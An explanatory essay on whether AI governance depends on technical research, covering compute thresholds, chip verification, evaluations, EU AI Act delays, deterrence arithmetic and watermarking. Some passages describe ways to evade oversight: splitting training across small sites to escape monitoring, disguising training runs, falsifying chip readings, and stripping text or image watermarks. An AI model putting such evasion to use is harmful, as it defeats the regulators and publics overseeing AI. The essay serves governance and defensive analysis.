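# Does AI governance need technical research?

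## What counts as technical work in AI governance, and what is in dispute?

AI governance is the set of rules, norms and institutions through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. It includes laws such as the European Union's 2024 AI Act, AI companies' internal policies, the work of government testing institutes and proposed treaties between states. Technical AI governance is the technical analysis and tools that support AI governance. People in this field test what AI models can do, work out how an inspector could tell what a data centre is computing, or design ways to protect models from theft. Technical safety research is a different field that aims to make AI systems themselves safer.

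Researchers disagree about how much AI governance depends on this technical work. Many hold that a rule will fail unless someone first learns how to measure what AI systems can do and check whether developers comply. Others argue that liability law, disclosure requirements, inspection and political agreement can go ahead with current knowledge, and that waiting for better tools is a mistake. Some of the disagreement is over wording, because people use "technical work" to mean different activities and make claims of very different strength in the same words.

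### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power that a developer uses to train or run a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Lawmakers use training compute as a rough stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. The AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is a figure like this one, above which legal duties apply.

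An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Verification checks whether a developer's or a state's claim about its AI activity is true. For example, a company may run a sound evaluation of its model's knowledge of weapons and publish the score, but an outsider would still need verification to know that the company tested the model it sells.

A standard is an agreed written specification of how to do something, such as test a model or document its training data. In EU law, a firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

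### The field and its grid

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), a survey with more than thirty authors, is the fullest account of the field. According to the survey, technical work can identify where governance needs to intervene, inform decisions by showing which measures would be effective, and enhance governments' options by providing means of enforcement or compliance.

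Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis systems, is an example of technical work that identifies a problem. It found that products from IBM, Microsoft and other firms performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types, and IBM updated its systems in response (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*). Other work informs a decision. For example, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that proposes an international agreement to restrict AI training, simulated whether a developer could evade a compute threshold by spreading a training run over many small sites. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers, he found that hardware costing under $4 billion would be enough to pass 10^26 FLOP, the highest threshold in current regulation, at sites too small to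 trigger monitoring. This result gives legislatures reason to add other measures, such as chip tracking, to a threshold. A third kind of work enhances the options by building something that a regulator or a treaty partner can use, and it includes most research on verification.

Reuel and Bucknall's survey sorts the field's problems into a grid of four targets (data, compute, models and deployment) and six capacities that a governing body might want. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) restates the six capacities in short definitions. The questions in the right-hand column below are examples.

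| Capacity | Meaning | A question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating a system's technical properties, risks and wider effects | Does a face-recognition system make more errors for some groups? |
| Access | Letting outsiders examine systems and obtain data without unreasonable intrusion on privacy | Can an auditor study a model without being able to copy it? |
| Verification | Checking claims about a system's development, behaviour or safety | Are these chips training a model, though their owner denies it? |
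| Security | Protecting the parts of a system from unauthorised access, use or tampering | Can a company stop an intruder from stealing its model? |
| Operationalisation | Turning governance methods into institutional practice | What must a developer do to satisfy a legal duty of "adversarial testing"? |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development, use and effects change | Which firms and states control the supply of AI chips? |

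For example, Reuel and colleagues place two problems in the cell for verification and compute: confirming where AI chips are and what they are doing. Location matters for export controls because a government that forbids chip sales to one country wants to know whether chips sold to another have ended up there. One proposed method has the chip reply to a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

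Confirming what a chip is doing is harder. The same hardware that trains a model can also render graphics, simulate physics or run a finished model, and its owner will not want an inspector reading the data. Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari have built a program, called a classifier, that distinguishes training from other work using signs such as memory use and power consumption, without reading what is on the chip. They also describe how to build classifiers for disguised training runs. An owner could still try to falsify the readings before they reach the classifier, so it also needs a trustworthy source of data, and providing one is a separate engineering problem.

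Researchers have not covered the grid evenly. Pozniak and Sania screened almost 80,000 records for papers that evaluate AI systems in foreign policy. The 12 they found dealt overwhelmingly with assessment and seldom with access, verification or security. Their screen relied mostly on titles and abstracts and covered one narrow domain, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

### Tools, measurements and staff

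"Technical work" can mean research to create a tool that doesn't exist yet, such as the training classifier. This research may take years and may fail, so a law that assumes it will succeed risks relying on a tool that is never built.

Technical work can also mean measurement with existing tools. After Gender Shades, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and reported in 2019 that they worked significantly better for some demographic groups than for others. This mainly took money, patience and access to the products. But the line between such measurement and research is not sharp. Gender Shades drew on a dataset and a method that NIST had developed earlier, and Whittlestone and Clark want governments to create new measures where they find none.

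A third sense is expert staff, people inside a ministry or regulator who can read a company's safety report and notice what is missing from it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) treat staff and research as separate needs in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They call for targeted research to make current regulatory proposals workable, and for more technical expertise within governing institutions to set priorities, turn them into concrete policies and enforce them.

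These differences affect what a piece of evidence supports. If a regulator misreads a test report, that shows a need for better staff, but it is little evidence of whether the science of testing is adequate. If nobody can reliably tell AI-written text from human text, hiring more engineers will not produce the detector that a labelling rule needs. Much of the case for "technical research" is really a case for staff or routine measurement, which a government can buy now.

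### How the idea developed

Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, made an early and fairly modest version of the proposal in 2021. They argued that AI surprises governments because governments lack detailed and timely information about it. They proposed measurement, meaning gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring, meaning continued measurement over time. Their pilot projects included competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, counts of research papers by country, and national records of harm from AI. They imagined governments testing products that any customer could buy, and did not ask for access to companies' internal workings. They predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap in knowledge between government and industry would widen, and private firms would fund measurement schemes that suited their own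 commercial interests.

By 2022 some researchers concerned with large-scale risks from AI were describing technical governance as a line of work separate from safety research. Their list was closer to engineering than Whittlestone and Clark's, and included devices on chips or network switches that would reveal large training runs, security for trained models, forecasts of AI progress, and technical standards. One person involved estimated that about 8 to 15 people then did such work full time with those risks in mind. Many more did similar work for other reasons, so the figure doesn't show how many people had the relevant skills.

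Technical AI governance took academic form in two 2024 papers. In *Position*, Reuel and colleagues compared EU, US and Chinese policy texts with the state of the technology and reported gaps between them. *Open Problems*, which contains the definition and the grid, followed within weeks. The first ICML workshop on the subject, the *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025), took place in Vancouver that July. Its premise, according to *technical infrastructure for ai oversight*, an announcement from the European policy institute interface, was that "policies exist on paper" but regulators and companies often lack the technical tools to implement them.

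A second workshop met in Seoul on 10 July 2026. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, the organisers, Soder and Wei, defined the field much as the 2024 survey had. They gave evaluations, safeguards and access controls as examples, and said the field still lacked a consistent venue of its own. MIRI's team brought six papers, three of them on methods for checking how chips are used. Ambitions had grown a good deal since Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, from watching the public market to confirming what happens inside a rival state's data centre.

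### Three claims and their opposites

The broadest claim in the debate is that no AI rule works without technical research, and the opposing claim is that some rules need none. Slogans often imply the broad claim, but hardly anyone defends it when pressed. The title of the ICML position paper "Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance" comes close, but in the text Reuel, Soder and colleagues write that regulations "sometimes" depend on technical solutions that are not yet feasible. They also reject "techno-solutionist" approaches, which assume that technology by itself can fix the harms of AI.

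MIRI offers a counterexample to the claim that all AI rules need technical research. In a paper on how states could verify limits on AI research, Aaron Scher examines more than twenty methods, from automated review of training code to international search warrants. MIRI singles out legal protection for whistleblowers as easy to implement and "requiring no technical R&D". This judgment carries some weight because MIRI's team builds verification tools and has no motive to belittle them, but it does not establish how much whistleblowers would catch.

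There is real disagreement over a narrower claim, that certain rules fail without technical research. Opponents argue that people, law and access to premises are enough even for those rules. For example, an honest developer can easily comply with a duty to notify the authorities of a large training run, but as Reuel, Soder and colleagues pointed out, a regulator in 2024 had no method for verifying whether a large model was in training.

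*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a case study of three types of arms agreement, concludes that verification for AI could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, provided that substantial preparation comes first. The technical part of that preparation is developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. The other part, which is work for lawyers and diplomats, is setting up an early, incomplete verification system with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly.

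AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* states the opposing view most bluntly. It concerns an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, which many people regard as the hardest case. New verification tools "would be nice", it argues, "but they are not a prerequisite". Under its proposal, called whole-lab inspection, each side could place human inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages, work logs, code and computing records.

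Both sides in this exchange agree that someone must check compliance, but they disagree about what a government would tolerate. Inspectors who can read everything may well catch a violation, but they also see much that has nothing to do with the agreement. Privacy-preserving tools are appealing because they would reveal less. The case for new tools is therefore strong if states would reject intrusive inspectors, but otherwise weaker than it looks.

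Another disputed claim is that technical work is now the scarcest input to AI governance, so extra money and talent should go there first. Opponents think political will, or legal and political expertise, is scarcer. The claim about priorities does not follow from the narrower claim that certain rules depend on technical work. Even if a treaty depends on a technical tool, the tool might be easier to obtain than countries' signatures.

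Head counts do not show whether technical governance is short of people. One count of AI safety organisations in 2025 found roughly 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones, but it had no category for technical governance. It counted specialist evaluators as technical safety workers and split the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute between the two categories. *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding*, a forum post, argues that the communities working on law, politics and governance are very small compared with the technical one. However, the technical work it refers to is research on making AI systems behave well, so a reader could accept the argument and still think that technical governance is short of people.

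AI Frontiers identifies political will as what is missing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that verification research can change what is politically possible later, by lowering the cost of a future agreement and easing the security concerns that stand in its way. Political will presumably affects research too, since a government that badly wanted an agreement would fund the work. Peter Barnett of MIRI argues for acting soon, because the spread of AI hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could each make restrictions unworkable if governments wait too long. He recommends promptly tracking chips, developing verification technology and getting the United States and China to share information, which together require technical and diplomatic work at the same time.

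## Why would a rule fail without technical backing?

Several things must happen before a law against dangerous AI models changes what a company does. Lawmakers or regulators must define "dangerous", testers must be able to measure whether a model fits the definition, and the regulator must be able to find out when a company has broken the rule. The company must also expect a penalty that outweighs what it gains from the breach. The argument for technical research is that a rule fails if any of these conditions is missing, and that meeting some of them requires research.

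*AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, a 2022 forum post, argues that regulators must be able to catch violators and then penalise or stop them "as quickly, consistently, and harshly as is needed to prevent serious violations". The enforcement method must also be acceptable to politicians, so it can't expose too many commercial or military secrets or be extremely expensive. According to the post, nobody had an acceptable way to tell whether a developer was training an unsafe system in a distant data centre, and engineers would have to create one.

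### From aim to penalty

A rule might forbid companies to release any model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The rule would have to define "help", because a biology textbook also helps. The regulator might decide that a model breaks the rule if untrained people complete a list of laboratory tasks at least twice as often with it as with a search engine. Without some such threshold, a company could release a dangerous model and claim to have obeyed the rule, while a more cautious company holds back a harmless one.

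A regulator can also misapply a definition it already has. Reuel and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 groundings. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp the risks of flight-control software implicated in the crashes, so the software ended up in a low-risk category and escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed. Better-informed staff would have helped more here than new research.

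Once there is a definition, the regulator needs a test that gives roughly the same result whoever runs it. If one laboratory finds that a model doubles amateurs' success and another finds no effect, the company will cite the second, and the regulator will struggle to prove a breach.

Even a good test is no use if a company doesn't disclose a model that it uses only in-house. Technical methods such as monitoring chip activity could reveal the model, but so could an inspector or an employee who reports the company. Enforcement requires some way to detect undisclosed models, but engineers don't necessarily have to invent a new one.

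Finally, an unreliable test would weaken the penalty for breaking the rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the AI Act's penalty clause for general-purpose models, the Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first hear the developer's side and find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If experts measure a danger in contradictory ways, a developer could argue that it was not negligent to miss it.

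Actual penalties may also fall well short of the legal maximum. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that regulators often publish guidance with an enforcement policy, under which a firm that followed the guidance only has to correct the failure going forward. No system of rules can prevent every failure, so regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated ones. The paper argues that a duty that looks absolute becomes, in practice, closer to a duty of due diligence.

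### Gaps in the policy texts of 2024

Reuel and colleagues examined five policy texts for requirements that went beyond the technology of the time. The texts were the AI Act, two sets of Chinese provisions (one on recommendation algorithms, the other on deepfakes and other AI-generated content), and two American documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Executive Order 14110. The Blueprint was never binding, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The table gives one gap from each of the survey's four areas and the link of the chain it affects.

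| Area | What the text asks for | What was missing in 2024 | Link affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | AI Act: data sets with suitable statistical properties, with attention to possible bias | An agreed definition of fairness | Definition |
| Compute | AI Act: developers notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP | A way to verify whether a large model is in training | Detection |
| Models | AI Act: evaluation with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols | Any evaluation at all for many risks, and confidence in those that existed | Measurement |
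| Outputs | Executive Order 14110: standards and techniques for labelling and detecting AI-generated content | Reliable detection of AI content that carries no mark | Detection |

Research alone cannot settle what a fairness rule should require. Suppose that 90% of the loan applicants in one group would repay, and 80% of those in another. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly, and lent to everyone who would repay and no one else, would approve 90% of the first group and 80% of the second. To approve both groups at the same rate, it would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. Researchers can show that lending strictly by repayment conflicts with equal approval rates, but choosing between these two ideas of fairness is a political decision, and a legislature could write either one into law without new research.

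The gap for outputs is more clearly technical. Researchers had made significant progress on watermarks, hidden signals that a developer builds into a model's text, images or sound. But watermarks help only where someone has added them, and people who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid them. Reuel and colleagues found that unmarked AI content was difficult to detect in every medium.

The survey describes the technology of mid-2024. MIRI has since built a classifier for spotting training runs, which the survey listed as an open research topic. This narrows the compute gap somewhat, though a chip's owner could still falsify its readings. The gap for models was still open when Jacob Steinhardt wrote *Building technology to drive AI governance*, after California passed SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI developers. He noted that without reproducible sets of evaluations, developers largely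 define how their own systems are measured, which makes results hard to compare. He also described compute accounting, or tracking large training runs, as still in its early stages.

Reuel and colleagues picked out examples of mismatch and did not count how many requirements in each text were feasible, so their survey is good evidence that these gaps existed but weak evidence of how common such gaps are. They also looked only for missing technology, so they could not have found a rule that failed because nobody imposed a fine.

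### Steinhardt's case for measurement and lower costs

Steinhardt goes further than the survey, arguing that technology has often driven governance by changing what people know and how much good behaviour costs. He thinks political will is not the only bottleneck for AI, because voters and policymakers already have some appetite for regulation but lack measurement, cheap evaluation tools and well-specified policy options. He writes for technically skilled people who are deciding what to work on, and invites them to join groups such as Transluce, where he works on this kind of measurement. His work there gives him a stake in the answer, but also first-hand experience of the problem.

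Steinhardt sees several uses for measurement. It can show where a technology is heading, as records of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere did for climate policy. For AI, he cites the research organisation METR, which tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Such a measure needs updating: METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, called results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Measurement can also change companies' incentives without a law. AI companies already compete for places on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and Steinhardt thinks they would also compete over published scores for deception or flattery. Finally, measurement lets regulators enforce requirements that would otherwise be too vague to enforce.

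Companies and regulators will not routinely do what is very expensive. METR often spends months of staff time on a single set of evaluations, since people must attempt the same tasks for comparison and someone must work out why the AI system succeeded or failed. Steinhardt expects automation to make this cheaper, much as solar power became cheaper as production grew. Technology could also give companies less reason to refuse an audit. A secure enclave, which is a protected area of a computer, could let an auditor analyse a model without being able to copy it.

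His historical evidence includes methane leaks, fuel economy and milk, each of which has a later or longer history that bears on his argument.

Oil and gas operations leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. Steinhardt writes that operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and that the imaging led the EU to set standards for imported fossil fuels. The United Nations runs a system that sends satellite alerts to governments and companies, but only 13% of alerts lead to any response, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). Even that figure overstates the system's success, because the UN Environment Programme's report *Invisible but not unseen* counts it as a response when someone sends the programme information about a leak, whether or not anyone has repaired it.

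The response rate was 1% in 2024 and has grown as the system has matured, which gives Steinhardt some support. But countries that receive alerts from the same system respond at very different rates. Thirteen now answer at least 80% of their alerts, and nine of those answer every one, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). Some of them may receive few alerts, but satellites still cannot explain most of the difference between governments that answer and those that don't.

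The EU rule has also run into trouble. It requires importers to show that producers abroad monitor, report and verify their emissions to a standard equivalent to the EU's, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EU Methane Regulation* (2026). After the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted energy supplies in 2026, importers feared they could not find enough compliant fuel. In November, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to move the start date from January 2027 to January 2029, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026). The delay is partly practical, because many producers do not yet measure their emissions to the EU's standard, but the energy shortage is what made enforcement too difficult politically.

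**Fuel economy.** A chassis dynamometer is a set of rollers that simulates the resistance of a road, so a tester can run a car indoors under the same conditions every time. Steinhardt credits it with making possible the US fuel-economy standards, which set an average that each carmaker's fleet must reach. The dynamometer helped turn an aim into an enforceable number, but it did not guarantee compliance. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* records that some carmakers chose to pay the fines and keep selling less efficient vehicles at high profit margins.

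In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum penalty for missing fuel economy standards to $0.00 but left the standards in place, according to the law firm Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. Stellantis, the parent company of Chrysler, had paid $190.7 million for missing the requirements in 2019 and 2020. Regulators then told carmakers they would face no fines for any model year back to 2022, as Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025) reported. The definition, the test and the means of detection all still exist, but a carmaker that misses the standard pays nothing.

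Steinhardt illustrates the effect of falling costs with pasteurised milk. Subsidised milk depots first proved that there was a market for it, commercial investment then made it cheaper, and mandatory standards later reduced typhoid outbreaks. But the step from cheap technology to mandatory standard could be slow. Chicago's law first mentioned pasteurisation in 1908 but did not fully require it until 1916, according to *Pure Milk Is Better Than Purified Milk* (2016), a history of the city's policy. Few politicians spoke up for it, and officials had to work out how to fit it into policy and daily practice.

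Cities made milk safer before they required pasteurisation. In the late nineteenth century, sellers skimmed milk and diluted it with water, then added dyes, caramel and salt to hide this. Inspectors enforced a well-defined minimum standard, and Anderson, Charles and colleagues (2022), in *Safeguarding Consumers through Minimum Quality Standards*, estimate that inspections between 1880 and 1910 reduced deaths from waterborne and foodborne disease by 8 to 19%. This supports Steinhardt's view that a measurable standard matters, and shows how much cities could gain from having inspectors enforce one.

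All three cases fit the weaker version of Steinhardt's claim, that political will is not the only bottleneck. They give less support to his advice that building technology is the most effective thing a technically skilled person can do. In the methane and fuel economy cases, the technology worked, and the problem was what governments did with the results.

### How much detection does a penalty need?

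Economists have a simple model of how detection and penalties work together. Let *p* be the probability that a regulator detects a breach and imposes the fine, *F* the size of the fine and *g* the company's gain from breaking the rule. A company that cares only about its average profit will comply when

*p* × *F* ≥ *g*.

Suppose an AI company has an annual turnover of $50 billion and could gain $300 million by skipping a required safety test. If the fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, the company complies when *p*, the chance of being caught, is at least 20% ($300 million divided by $1.5 billion). The regulator can therefore miss four breaches out of five and still deter this company.

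The required probability changes quickly with the other figures:

| Gain from the breach | Fine | Lowest detection probability that deters |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $3 billion (6% of turnover) | 10% |
| $300 million | $1.5 billion (3%) | 20% |
| $300 million | $500 million (1%) | 60% |
| $300 million | $250 million (0.5%) | None: the fine is smaller than the gain |
| $2 billion | $1.5 billion (3%) | None: the fine is smaller than the gain |

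A state can save money on enforcement by doubling the fine for a breach and halving the probability of detection, because the average cost to the offender stays the same. The dictionary of economics entry *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) explains that the economist Gary Becker drew attention to this in 1968. This is a serious argument for not waiting for research, since a legislature can double a maximum fine with one vote, but doubling the chance of detecting a secret training run may take years of engineering.

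Damage to a company's reputation strengthens the effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar model to India's data-protection law, with illustrative figures of 100 million rupees a year for compliance, a maximum fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. With these figures, a firm complies if the chance that it will suffer a data breach and be sanctioned is above about 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine, since the fine is already large. But with such a low threshold, a regulator with modest capacity would probably be enough, provided firms believe it will act.

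The same detection probability is much easier to reach for some rules than for others. Anyone can see that a company has failed to publish a required safety report, so *p* is close to 100% without any new tools. A secret training run is very hard to detect without them. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, makes a similar distinction. He considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but argues that a verification problem makes developing frontier models fundamentally harder to police than earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

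Detection can also depend on how far a company breaks the rule. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) studies companies that copy a rival's AI model by training their own on its outputs. In the paper's model of this behavior, the chance of detection depends on how much text the copier has taken. Penalties can prevent nearly all copying, but only if detection is reliable.

The model makes the simplifying assumptions that a company knows the odds, cares only about money and decides as a single unit. But a manager who expects to leave before any investigation may take a gamble that is bad for the company, and many companies obey laws without doing this calculation.

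### Where larger penalties stop working

Legislatures cannot raise fines without limit. The AI Act caps them at 3% of turnover for most large developers and requires each fine to be proportionate to the breach. Even without a legal cap, a company cannot pay more than it owns. A young AI company with few assets therefore risks little by breaching a rule, and it may gain a very large market.

If even a minor breach brings the maximum fine, a company that has already committed one has no financial reason to avoid a major one. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a polluter choosing between releasing a small or a large amount of a pollutant into a river. To discourage the larger release, the law has to keep the fine for the smaller one well below the maximum.

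Wrongful findings are a deeper problem, and here better measurement does something that a larger fine cannot always do. A regulator may clear a guilty company or punish an innocent one. Let *a* be the probability that an investigation clears a guilty company, *c* the probability that it condemns an innocent one, and *p* now the chance of an investigation. A guilty company expects to pay *p*(1 − *a*)*F*, and an innocent one expects to pay *pcF*. Only the difference between these amounts gives the company a reason to obey, so it complies when

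*p* × *F* × (1 − *a* − *c*) ≥ *g*.

If the regulator in the worked example clears 30% of the guilty companies it investigates and condemns 10% of the innocent ones, the term in brackets falls to 0.6, so the chance of investigation has to rise from 20% to about 33%. A larger fine could compensate instead, but it would also fall on innocent companies and might drive some of them out of the market. If the test is no better than tossing a coin, *a* and *c* are each 50% and the term in brackets is zero. A company is then equally likely to be fined whether or not it complies, so no fine gives it a reason to comply.

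Penalties are also limited when harm is irreversible, because a fine that deters companies on average cannot reverse a catastrophe caused by one it did not deter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem with two countries that have agreed to hold back AI development. In its main example, the country that is behind would need to keep a secret project hidden for 12 months to gain a useful lead. A detection probability of about 32% within that time is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheats anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged the odds, succeeds about 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would require inspectors to make findings about six times as often.

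A government might try to avoid having to measure models by making companies pay for whatever harm they cause. Polinsky and Shavell note that under strict liability, which applies whether or not the company was at fault, the authority only needs to measure the harm. But strict liability works poorly when the harm exceeds the company's assets. They point out that the law can instead punish a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, before it causes harm, and that the penalty can then be smaller because most such acts do not end in disaster. To do this, the authority must be able to recognise a substandard tank. Similarly, a regulator that wants to punish the release of a dangerous AI model before it hurts anyone needs a definition of a dangerous model and a test that can identify one.

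## Have AI laws failed for lack of technical means, or for other reasons?

AI laws that have already run into trouble can help test whether rules fail mainly because nobody has built the technology they need. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Several governments now require AI companies to mark generated content with signals that people can remove. Few employers have published the audits that a New York City law on hiring software calls for. US federal agencies have left AI duties undone or lost them when a new president took office. Something technical was missing in most of these cases, but that alone does not show that the rules would have worked with it.

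### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it has a sensitive purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control, or is a safety component of a product such as a toy or a medical device. The company that supplies the system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Legislators left the details, such as what error rate is appropriate for a program that screens job applications, to harmonised standards.

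The European Commission first asks Europe's standards organisations to write a standard. A committee of experts drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks the text against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law only after that reference is published. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to work out for itself what the law requires and defend its answer to a regulator.

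In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards on ten subjects by the end of April 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed the deadline. In October 2025 the two organisations took exceptional steps to speed up the work, such as letting a draft be published after one successful vote instead of two. According to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the standards, the Commission's guidelines and the systems for assessing whether products conform were all still in development in July 2026.

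The EU delayed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to start. The duties for stand-alone systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Part of the reasoning, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies should have the standards, common specifications and guidelines before the requirements begin.

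Some of what JTC 21 had to standardise was scientifically unsettled. For example, there is no agreed test of whether a system is robust enough for use in hiring, and a committee cannot standardise a measurement its members do not know how to make. But the ten subjects also included record-keeping and quality management, which other industries have standardised for decades. For these, the committee mainly needed a way to reach agreement and experts with time to draft. More people with technical training would probably have helped, though mostly as drafters. Reuel and colleagues note that standards bodies draw most of their experts from the industry being regulated.

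The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if standards are late, and following these carries the same presumption of compliance. The Commission itself had to issue guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026, and it missed that deadline too. For most stand-alone systems, the supplier assesses its own compliance whether or not a standard exists. The main exception is biometric systems, where the supplier must use an outside assessor if there is no standard to follow. The duties could therefore legally have started in August 2026, although companies would have faced more expense and uncertainty.

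The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025 without a harmonised standard. In place of one, independent experts working for the Commission wrote a code of practice in about nine months, which companies could sign to show how they would comply. The code was two months late, and the science of testing such models was no more settled than that of testing hiring software. This suggests that a missing standard need not stop a law if officials are willing to use a substitute.

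Standards were not the only reason for the pressure to delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause and complained of overlapping and complex rules. The Omnibus is part of a wider EU programme to cut regulatory burdens, and its official title, quoted in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), includes the word "simplification". The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the law aims both to reduce the burden on companies and to deal with acknowledged problems of implementation. The law also added new prohibited practices, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* points out, so it was not simply deregulation.

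The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards. During the negotiations, legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Legislators would probably not have agreed to this if they had thought the duties unworkable without standards, though they may have expected sixteen months to be enough, and fixed dates give companies more certainty. On balance, the missing standards were a genuine reason for some delay, but politics explains why the EU chose delay over a substitute for the standards. If JTC 21 had delivered in April 2025, the companies asking for a pause would probably still have wanted one, but they would have lost their best argument for it.

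### Marking AI-generated content

Technical limits matter much more for laws that require companies to mark their AI systems' output. The simplest mark is metadata, a note stored in a file that identifies it as AI-generated. Metadata is easy to add and read, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark lasts longer because it is part of the words, pixels or sound.

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it has several plausible candidates. In a common type of watermark, a program uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the whole vocabulary at random into two halves, "green" and "red", and makes the model slightly more likely to pick a green token. The division changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens. Ordinary text should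 contain about half, so the detector measures how far the count departs from half:

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) ÷ (√*T*/2)

*T* is the number of tokens and *G* the number of green ones. If 150 out of 200 tokens are green, *z* is about 7.1. Unmarked text would score that high by chance less than once in a trillion times. A detector that flags any text scoring 4 or more would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 30,000. That is a low rate for a teacher checking essays, but a platform that scanned 10 million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag about 300 of them.

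Suppose someone replaces half of the passage's tokens at random. A token still carries the signal only if both it and the one before it are unchanged, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected number of green tokens falls from 150 to about 112, and *z* falls to about 1.8, a score that about one in 26 unmarked texts would reach. A text five times as long, edited similarly, would still score just under 4. Longer texts are easier to detect, but many reviews and social media posts are very short. The method is also weak where only one next word makes sense, as in a quotation or much computer code, because there is no real choice of word to influence.

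Images offer more room for a hidden signal, but people can remove it from images too. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested UnMarker, a removal tool that needs no access to the detectors, on seven kinds of image watermark. After UnMarker processed the images, detectors found even the most durable watermark only 43% of the time. Watermarks hold up much better against ordinary copying and compression than against a deliberate attack like this one.

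Governments have partly accounted for these limits in their rules. Article 50 of the AI Act requires suppliers of generative AI to give its output machine-readable marks that are robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". A draft code of practice from December 2025 states that no single technique is good enough and calls for several at once, such as metadata combined with an invisible watermark. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both a visible label and one in the metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them, and they oblige platforms to check for labels and forbid people to remove labels maliciously. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and sound, and to provide a free tool for detecting them. It doesn't cover text,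 which has the least room for a watermark.

A company can satisfy most of these requirements with present tools. The rules may work reasonably well for getting honest companies to disclose what their products generate, though they are too new for much evidence on compliance. They do not reliably help people recognise deception, because many capable models are free to download and a user who runs one at home can usually switch the watermark off. Content without a watermark may therefore still be AI-generated.

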